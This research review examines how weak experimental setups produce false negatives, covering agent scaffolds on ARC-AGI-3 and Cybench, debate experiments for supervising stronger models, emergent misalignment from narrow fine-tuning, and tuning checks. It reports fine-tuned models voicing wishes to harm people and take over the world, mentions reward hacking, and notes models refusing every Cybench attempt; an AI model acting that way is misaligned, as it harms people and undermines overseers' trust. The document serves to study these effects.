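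Using only results from the simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. Including the best public results brought the date forward by almost two years, to March 2026. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% with the best public results included. They think this is because people had put far less effort into improving scaffolds for Cybench. If so, a small gap between a simple scaffold and the best available one may only mean that little work has gone into building better ones.

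### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

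| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra have since shown a large effect too.

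One view is that the top score is due to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test that supports this concern. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

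The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any game, which supports crediting the model. It provides general memory features that OpenAI also uses in training and in its products. These features can't produce a near-perfect score by themselves, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with them. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games in its own harness, while Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a meaningful step change".

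Both the model and the harness made a large difference. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two effects, because Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so 55 of the 92 points between the two scores remain when the harness is the same. The other 37 come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter. The 62.7% score clearly underestimates what Astra can do with its normal memory.

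The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. But like any shared setting, it can be unfair, because discarding hidden reasoning probably hurts some models more than others. In the table, no reasoning beats low reasoning, perhaps because a model that does no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, with clear labels.

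### When a larger budget doesn't help

Raising the token limit may not help an agent, even one that often reaches it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Government testers from several countries ran two open models on Cybench's 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. One of them, Model E, reached the limit in about 81% of its failures. When the testers doubled the limit to 5 million, Model E's success rate barely changed.

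Doubling the budget is a modest test, since AISI found its late successes with a fivefold increase. But the testers also calculated what the scores would have been at smaller limits, and found little improvement beyond 1 million tokens. Going from 1 million to 5 million tokens is 2.3 doublings, which should have raised Model E's score by about 12 points at the rate in AISI's example. Seah and colleagues conclude that the model was using its tokens unproductively and that the limit didn't cause its failures. Two changes to the prompt made no significant difference either. The null result looks sound for this model and scaffold, though a different scaffold might have helped.

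Model F reached the token limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench tasks. In the rest, it had usually given up long before. More tokens can't help once the model has abandoned a run, and the token limit doesn't show whether it gave up too soon.

A larger budget can still raise scores on Cybench. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found that another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, improved from 76.1% to 86.4% when they raised the spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt. On a benchmark of defensive security investigations, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the same model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The value of a larger budget therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a budget that is ample for one combination may not be enough for another.

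An agent can also score 0% for reasons unrelated to its budget. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106 of 117. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures but attribute Fable's 0% to its safety restrictions, not to a lack of ability.

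## Alignment findings that were weak in the first setup: debate, and emergent misalignment in small models

A poor first setup can also hide an effect in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Debate, a new method for supervising AI systems, failed its first tests with human readers but passed a later one. Emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, seemed to occur only in very large models until researchers changed the training data.

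*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question in short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but each debater can point out flaws in the other's claims, so the hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win. In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

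### Short debates about science-fiction stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate on people. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading test, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, and could also look at the whole story in that time.

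On the questions whose wrong answers had passed both of the study's plausibility tests, the workers got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets, and 71.7% with the snippets and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments did not help because the writers had produced them independently, so neither side answered the other.

Parrish and colleagues tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers added a counter-argument to each argument, and the researchers kept the better half of 32 judges and raised the time limit to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and snippets picked the right answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded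 that for reading questions, debate "is not a helpful format".

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same source of questions and got a very different result. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story, while the judges saw only the debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong with equal probability, and the judge asks it questions. Human judges reached 78% with consultancy, and model judges 54%.

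Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most convincing one. They ranked 20 debaters by how often they won in a tournament, and judge accuracy rose strongly with a debater's rank. Being more persuasive helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, where no opponent contradicts false claims, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

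### Everything changed at once

The title of the 2024 paper suggests that better debaters explain the new verdict. But the studies differ in many other ways:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Professional writers | Professional writers | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments |
| Turns | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quotations | Snippets highlighted in the story | Snippets highlighted in the story | Quotes checked by a program |
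| What the judge could see of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16, selected from 32 | 21, selected from 30 |
| Help without debate | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | None |
| Accuracy without debate | 73.3% | 74.8% | 60% |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% | 72.2% | 88% |

The difference in baselines may matter most. Judges in the 2022 studies already had the story and the best quotations from both sides, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added to that evidence. Judges in the 2024 baseline had only the question and two answers. Judges in the two-turn study started at 74.8%, so they could not have gained 28 points.

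One of Khan and colleagues' tests supports Parrish and colleagues' earlier finding that quotations helped and arguments didn't. They gave a model judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge did best with the quotations alone, since any free text gave the debater defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. The two papers' results therefore agree more than their titles suggest, although this test used no human judges.

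The number of turns probably isn't the explanation. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one turn and two. Checking the quotations can't explain much either. It keeps debaters from inventing evidence when the judge can't see the story, but the writers in 2022 had highlighted their snippets in the text itself.

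The evidence that stronger debaters helped human judges is mixed. Judges were less accurate when the debaters were two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But accuracy was very similar for those two, even though their tournament ratings were 139 points apart and Claude 2.1 was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. In a trial run with an earlier GPT-4 and no selection of arguments, human judges already reached at least 86% accuracy. Each experiment used different questions, because a person can't judge the same question twice, so small differences mean little.

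*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) falls between the two sets of studies. Its judges could not read the story either. They were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With AI debaters they were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for AI consultants, so debate showed no advantage. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations as the humans, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. This is the best evidence that debater quality matters, because weak debaters made debate look useless in a setting where it could work. It also suggests that much of that quality is skill at finding the right quotation.

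### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Judges who can't read the story depend on the debaters for every fact. If debate helps only such judges, it may only be a way of passing on information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by running the same protocols on nine tasks. Some tasks had a text hidden from the judge, while others, including maths, logic and science questions, had no hidden text. All the judges were language models.

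Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this was an easy comparison to win because half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. The harder comparison was with a judge who answered the question alone. Debate won when the text was hidden from that judge, but it did not beat a judge who could read the text. On the other tasks it had a small advantage or none. Stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less than in earlier work, and selecting the most persuasive of several arguments had little effect. Strong debaters were not enough on their own, since Khan and colleagues had also found that debates between GPT-4 models didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions with no hidden text.

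Some of these null results may also be false negatives. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions and hardly at all to judge debates. If so, the judge is well prepared for the baseline but under-elicited in the debate condition.

Later results support this for some models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two it made no difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without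 checking it. This may explain why the critic didn't help, but with only five pairings it is still a hypothesis. One of the 14-point gains also shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) returned to human judges. People chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, and guessing at random the second time would also have raised accuracy to 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%,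 though that drop could be due to chance.

All of these experiments use debate to help a judge make a single decision. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and a null result on single decisions doesn't show whether it works for training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton's group as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

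### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow bad task could make it misbehave broadly, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't give such answers. Their results hinted that the effect depended on model size.

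The size of the effect also depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where they found the effect again, and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. The measure was how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one:

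| Model | Parameters | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, all with 120 billion parameters or fewer, showed no significant effect with either seed. Only models above 200 billion parameters showed one with both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold.

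The yes-or-no results for the medium-sized models are uncertain because small differences decided them. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B dropped by 0.99 points and counted as unaffected, while Qwen3-235B dropped by 1.02 and counted as affected. Training choices can also hide the effect. In GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of the usual one removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Someone who re-tested the original finding at that rate could easily have called it weak, even in the model where it was discovered.

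### Bad advice instead of bad code

Changing the training data produced much stronger effects in some smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025) on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 0 to 9% when trained on medical data. Size still matters, but a threshold of 200 billion parameters can't hold for every kind of data.

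Others have used bad financial advice and dangerous sports advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that earlier work found that all three kinds of advice were more effective than insecure code and produced more coherent answers. Coherence matters because the usual scoring counts an answer as misaligned only if it makes sense. If fine-tuning damages a small model so badly that it writes nonsense, the model can't score as misaligned, whatever else the training did.

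Rates of misaligned answers vary a lot even with similar data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found rates below 10% for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on the sports data.

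That last paper also shows why low rates are hard to interpret. Models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, such as aesthetic tastes, still had 5.9% of their coherent answers scored as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent after training on bad advice may therefore have little to do with the advice being bad. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code guards against wrongly attributing the rate to the harmful training data, which is easy to do when a percentage is reported alone.

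*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found almost no effect in Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most recent. The paper warns that low-rank fine-tuning may have changed this model less than the others, in which case the null result would reflect the training method and wouldn't show that the model resists misalignment. It also warns of a false positive, since a model that has lost ability can get worse alignment ratings without any change in its inclinations.

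### Which change made the difference?

The change in training data fairly clearly explains why the verdict on Qwen3-32B changed. The same model went from 0% to about 42%, so its size and design can't account for the difference. But several properties of a dataset can affect the result. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changing only the format of the training prompts, with the same content, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but later traced most of this to a difference in the length of the responses. Moving from code to medical advice changes the subject, the format and probably the length together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

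For debate, the cause is much less clear. Nobody in these studies reran the 2022 experiments while changing one factor at a time, as Porian and colleagues did for the scaling laws. The later experiments suggest that the hidden story and the weaker baseline are the most likely explanations for most of the 28 points, with better debaters contributing an unknown share. To separate these factors, researchers could give the 2022 judges debates by GPT-4-Turbo, or keep the human writers' arguments and hide the story from the judges.

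A researcher who stopped in 2022 would have concluded, too broadly, that debate doesn't help people answer hard questions. The null result still looks right for people who can consult the text and already have good quotations from both sides, and Parrish and colleagues said in their first paper that it was not strong evidence against debate in general. A researcher who stopped after training Qwen3-32B on insecure code would have made a worse mistake by concluding that models of that size don't become broadly misaligned, though the same conclusion would have been nearly right for the 8-billion-parameter model.

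## Checks for a training method that seems not to work

In most of the training cases so far, someone found the mistake later by rerunning the experiment more carefully. A researcher whose idea has lost to a baseline can run much the same checks before giving it up. The order matters because failing an early check makes the later ones pointless. For example, running more seeds doesn't help if the code silently skips the weight updates.

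### Reproduce a known gain

A *positive control* is a test on a case where researchers already know the effect exists. Before trusting a null result, the researcher runs an established method in the same code on the same data and checks whether it produces the known improvement. If it doesn't, the experiment can't detect improvements of that kind, so the null result isn't evidence against the new method.

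Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, used a control of this kind when changing hardware. The study is about distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". On one graphics card, halving the learning rate from 0.0001 had changed one method's score by 6.68 points. Before starting new experiments on a different card, Zhu decided that the same halving had to change the score by at least 4 points there too. It changed the score by 6.04 points. The control needed six runs, and runs took about 75 minutes each on the first card, so it took less than a day.

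The untrained student also scored differently on the new card, 63.46% instead of 64.97%, with the same weights, prompts and software. Tiny rounding differences had occasionally changed a token, which then changed the rest of the answer. Running the baseline on one card and the candidate on the other would have put an error of 1.5 points into the comparison.

Rounding can also cause a false negative directly. In later experiments, Zhu trained all the student's weights at learning rates as low as 0.000001. At that rate, one step of AdamW changes a typical weight by about one part in 10,000, but a common 16-bit number format can only represent changes of about one part in 250. The computer would have rounded away every update and produced what Zhu calls a "clean-looking flat result". Zhu stored the weights in a 32-bit format and, with almost no extra work, made the program stop if a sample of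 them had not changed.

A positive control should use an established method whose known gain is about as small as the one the researcher hopes to find, since an experiment that reproduces a 20-point gain can still miss a 1-point gain. The control also doesn't test the candidate method's settings, because the established method comes with settings that already work.

### Sweep past the best learning rate

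The next check is to sweep the learning rate separately for each method. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. They used two language models, three adapter sizes, three seeds and five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, for a total of 540 runs on maths problems. For each combination of method, model and size, they chose the rate with the best average score on 1,000 development problems and then tested it on 1,319 others. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the six methods scored within about a point of each other at every size.

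A learning-rate sweep is complete only if the best rate lies inside the range. If it is at one end, a better rate may lie beyond it, so Google's tuning guide recommends widening the range and searching again. This usually takes only a few more runs. Li and colleagues ran extra rates for one method, HRA, which adapts the weights through a series of reflections, but kept those results apart from the main comparison. With the original five rates, HRA trailed LoRA on their other model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 3.2, 1.3 and 0.9 points at the three sizes.

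Widening the range of learning rates won't help if every run above a certain rate breaks down and the best runs lie just below it. Google suspects that such a model is too unstable to train at higher rates. The candidate method may then need a different fix, such as the warm-up that made Nesterov momentum work in Dahl and colleagues' experiment.

Few published comparisons show that the researchers did this much. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced fine-tuning methods of this kind. Only seven clearly reported trying at least three learning rates for both the new method and the main baseline, and choosing among them on separate validation data. Most of the others were unclear on this, so the true number may be higher.

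### A deficit that tuning did not remove

A careful sweep sometimes confirms the original verdict. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles that a program can generate at any difficulty. Their method, frontier learning, keeps generating puzzles that the model solves sometimes but not reliably. Two of the baselines used a fixed set of difficulty levels. Uniform chose among them at random, and SEC favoured those that seemed most useful for training. On questions about dice probabilities, frontier learning reached 71.8%, SEC 33.3% and Uniform 31.9%.

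Every method had used a learning rate of 0.000001, so the baselines might have been under-tuned. Faro and colleagues therefore tried six rates for SEC and Uniform, from half the original rate to 50 times it. The original rate was the best or tied for the best. Higher rates made training unstable, and no rate lifted either baseline above about 35%. Because the best rate was inside the tested range and the baselines still trailed by more than 35 points, the learning rate is very unlikely to explain the gap.

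Running time doesn't explain it either. Frontier learning took 27.8 hours on this task and the fastest baseline took 18.7, but frontier learning had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours.

The sweep used one seed and varied only the learning rate, so other changes might still improve the baselines. The learning rate for frontier learning wasn't swept, but tuning it could only have widened the gap. At the baselines' average running times, the 12 runs would take nearly 240 hours, though the two at the original learning rate may already have existed. That is a lot of computing time for a check that changed nothing, but without it a reader could reasonably have attributed the gap to the shared learning rate.

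### Report every method at every rate

After a learning rate sweep, publishing the results for every method at every rate requires no further runs. The full table lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the learning rate, which they can't tell from results at a single rate.

Zhu's study is a good example. The student has 1.5 billion parameters and writes answers to school maths problems, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters scores every token. Ordinary distillation trains the student on all the tokens. Selective distillation, the newer idea, trains it only on the tokens that some rule picks out, here 5% of them. One such rule picks the places where the student's and the teacher's predictions differ most. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the untrained student:

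| Tokens used for training | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.000025 | Rate 0.0000125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.87 | +3.64 | +3.29 | +2.58 |
| Random 5% | −3.64 | +1.44 | +1.72 | – |
| 5% with the largest disagreement | −8.18 | −1.50 | −3.21 | −3.49 |
| Lead of "all" over "largest disagreement" | 10.05 | 5.14 | 6.50 | 6.07 |

Training on the selected tokens looks 10.1 points worse than training on all of them at a shared learning rate of 0.0001, but only 5.1 points worse at 0.00005. The gaps at the two lowest rates are 6.5 and 6.1 points, though with few seeds, so the result at 0.0001 exaggerates how much selection hurts. Both methods do best at 0.00005, but Zhu treats 5.1 as a comparison at a shared rate rather than the tuned difference, because the study had no separate data for choosing a rate.

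The gap varied far more when Zhu trained all the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. At a learning rate of 0.000002, which one published study had used, selection lowered the score by 3.6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. At five times that rate, selection lowered it by 34.0 points.

Rescaling the learning rate for each method according to the size of its gradients would not have helped here. The gradients differed by a factor of 15.5, but AdamW already evens out such differences, and its steps at a given learning rate were the same size across methods to within 2.2%.

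The learning rate can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Another selection rule, which picks the tokens where the student is least certain, beat random selection by 2.1 points at 0.00005 and by 4.0 points at 0.0001. Only the smaller difference was significant, because results varied much more between seeds at the higher rate. A researcher who tested only 0.0001 would have reported a null result, even though the rule scored higher than random selection at both rates.

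Zhu retracted several claims. With one seed, the ranking of the methods seemed to reverse between learning rates, but the reversal disappeared with three seeds. In an early version of the table, the larger gap was 5.2 times the smaller one, but the runs in one column were one-eighth as long as the rest. With equal lengths, the ratio was 2.0. The effect of the learning rate also did not reappear on a second set of maths problems, where selection lowered the score by 10.1 points at one rate and 10.9 at the other, although that set had only 325 problems, too few to detect an effect of 2 or 3 points. The factor of two has therefore been found only on one dataset and with one pair of models.

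The whole study, including discarded runs, took about 205 hours of computing. Testing four methods at four rates with three seeds each would take 60 hours at 75 minutes a run. For a large language model, a comparison like this is practical only at a smaller scale, and the best rates may change with model size.

### Plot the expected best score

A learning-rate table doesn't cover searches over several hyperparameters at once. In those searches, whether a method seems to work can depend on the number of trials, a finding for which Alderete and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Dodge and colleagues.

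A researcher can check for this using trials that have already run. Suppose a random search produced N validation scores, sorted from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, s_N. If we draw n of them at random, allowing repeats, the chance that all n are among the lowest k is (k/N)ⁿ. The best of the n is therefore s_k with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

expected best of n = Σ s_k × [(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over k from 1 to N

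In an invented example with five trials of each method, the baseline scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and the candidate scored 50, 60, 68, 74 and 78.

| Number of trials | Baseline, expected best | Candidate, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 76.1 |

The candidate does worse than the baseline with one or two trials and better with three or more. A researcher who gave each method two trials would probably have rejected the candidate. Its curve is still climbing steeply at five trials, so its search is less complete than the baseline's.

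The calculation requires no new training runs, but it needs the scores of all the trials, and many papers report only the best one. It also can't include a setting that nobody tried. In this example, the expected best of five is below the best score seen, because random draws can repeat one trial and miss another. The formula assumes random search, so it doesn't apply directly to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. The curve also depends on the search space, as Dahl and colleagues found when a broader space made AdamW look worse.

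A second search of the same space can pick different settings and produce a different score. Google calls this variation study variance and has found it larger than the variation between seeds in some cases and much smaller in others. With only five trials per method, as in the example, the point where the curves cross is very uncertain.

### Run enough seeds

Even with good settings, variation between seeds can hide a real improvement. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which comparisons with one run per method missed about three in four real improvements, and showed an improvement about one time in ten when there was none. At those rates, if 10 ideas in 100 were good, single-run comparisons would pick out two or three of them, along with about nine that do nothing.

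The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the improvement relative to the noise. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

standard error = s × √(2/n)

To detect a true difference d about 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

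Detecting an improvement of twice the standard deviation takes about 4 runs per method, one of equal size takes 16, and one half as large takes 64. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs, so this check quickly comes to need the most compute. With very few runs, the formula somewhat underestimates the number needed because s is uncertain.

One of Zhu's retractions involved a false negative of this kind. The selection rule normally uses the current student to decide which tokens to train on. Zhu also tested a frozen version, which keeps using the student as it was before training. With three seeds, the learning rate had a significant effect on the normal version, but its 2.63-point effect on the frozen version was not significant. Zhu concluded that freezing the rule removed the sensitivity to the learning rate. But a significant result for one method and a non-significant result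 for another don't show that the two differ. With 12 seeds, the effect on the frozen version was 2.89 points and clearly significant. Three seeds had been too few to distinguish an effect of about that size from chance.

It takes less compute to run the search with one seed and then repeat only the best setting of each method, which Google suggests as a way to measure the variation between runs. The repeats should use new seeds, and their average should exclude the original score, which probably benefited from luck because it was the best of many.

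Adding seeds only when a result is nearly significant also biases the outcome. After one of Zhu's comparisons narrowly missed significance with three seeds, Zhu increased both learning-rate conditions to five seeds and decided beforehand not to add any more. The estimated difference shrank from 5.4 points to 2.4.

Running more seeds doesn't make up for poor tuning. Li and colleagues' 2026 study, *DataFlex-RL*, ran 13 configurations with 12 matched seeds each, far more repetition than most studies can manage, and found no reliable gains from its new ways of choosing training data. But all the configurations shared a training recipe, so the null result is strong evidence about how those methods perform under that recipe and weaker evidence about how they could perform with settings tuned for each one.

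### Test whether the difference is small enough to ignore

If the candidate still shows no significant gain, the researcher needs an equivalence test to conclude that it makes no meaningful difference.

The researcher fixes the margin in advance as the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which is roughly the measured difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the test supports equivalence. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the candidate could be worse by more than the margin, and the other whether it could be better by more than that.

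With a margin of 2 points, invented results might look like this:

| Candidate minus baseline | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 0.4 | No meaningful difference |
| −0.4 | 1.5 | −2.9 to 2.1 | Undecided |
| +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| +3.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 to 4.5 | A meaningful gain |

The first two rows show the same measured difference, which is not statistically significant in either. Only the first supports dropping the candidate. The second is compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points or a gain of 2, so it is inconclusive. Alderete and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning passed this kind of test with the same 2-point margin.

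Calculating the interval takes no extra runs, but making it narrow enough may. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, each method needs at least 13 runs for the interval to fit inside a 2-point margin, even when the measured difference is exactly zero. Someone deciding whether to abandon an idea only needs the upper end of the interval to be below the smallest gain worth having, however low the lower end is.

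The equivalence margin has to suit the field. Zhu notes that published differences between selection rules are routinely about 1 to 3 points, so many of them would count as meaningless under a 2-point margin. An equivalence test also doesn't correct for mistakes in the tuning.

### Tuning until something works

Someone who keeps tuning a failed idea will eventually see it succeed by luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 single runs will on average be about 0.9 points above the true score. If the baseline had only one run, this looks like an improvement of 0.9 points. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this luck.

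A setting that happens to suit the particular questions in the test will do well on them with any seed, so rerunning with new seeds doesn't remove this kind of luck. The standard safeguard is to choose settings on validation data and use the test data only for the final result.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much harm it does to choose hyperparameters by test score. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks. In each search they tried 30 random settings, chose one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test data.

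| Task | Average inflation from choosing on the test data, across eight models | Searches in which both choices scored the same |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

Tuning on the test data usually inflated scores by less than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings hardly changed. On MRPC, two neighbouring models swapped places, but they were only 0.3 points apart.

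Tuning on the test data does more harm when only one side of a comparison does it. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.23% and RoBERTa 85.96% when both were tuned on validation data. If only RoBERTa had been tuned on the test data, it would have scored 87.13% and appeared to be 0.9 points ahead. A researcher trying to rescue a favourite idea is in this position, since the baseline's result is usually already fixed.

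Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to admit to tuning on the test set, and that it is fairly benign when everyone does it. Their experiments support this for short random searches. They acknowledge that a search guided by earlier results could exploit the test data more, and that they measured one search at a time, not the effect of many groups reusing the same test set for years. Disclosing the tuning is a good idea in any case, but it doesn't make a comparison fair if only one method was tuned on the test set.

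The other safeguard is to fix the search space and the number of trials and seeds for both methods before starting. If the best value lies at the edge of the search range and the range has to be extended, the baseline should get the same extension. Zhu wrote the decision rules as code in advance, after three mistakes in translating written rules into analysis code.

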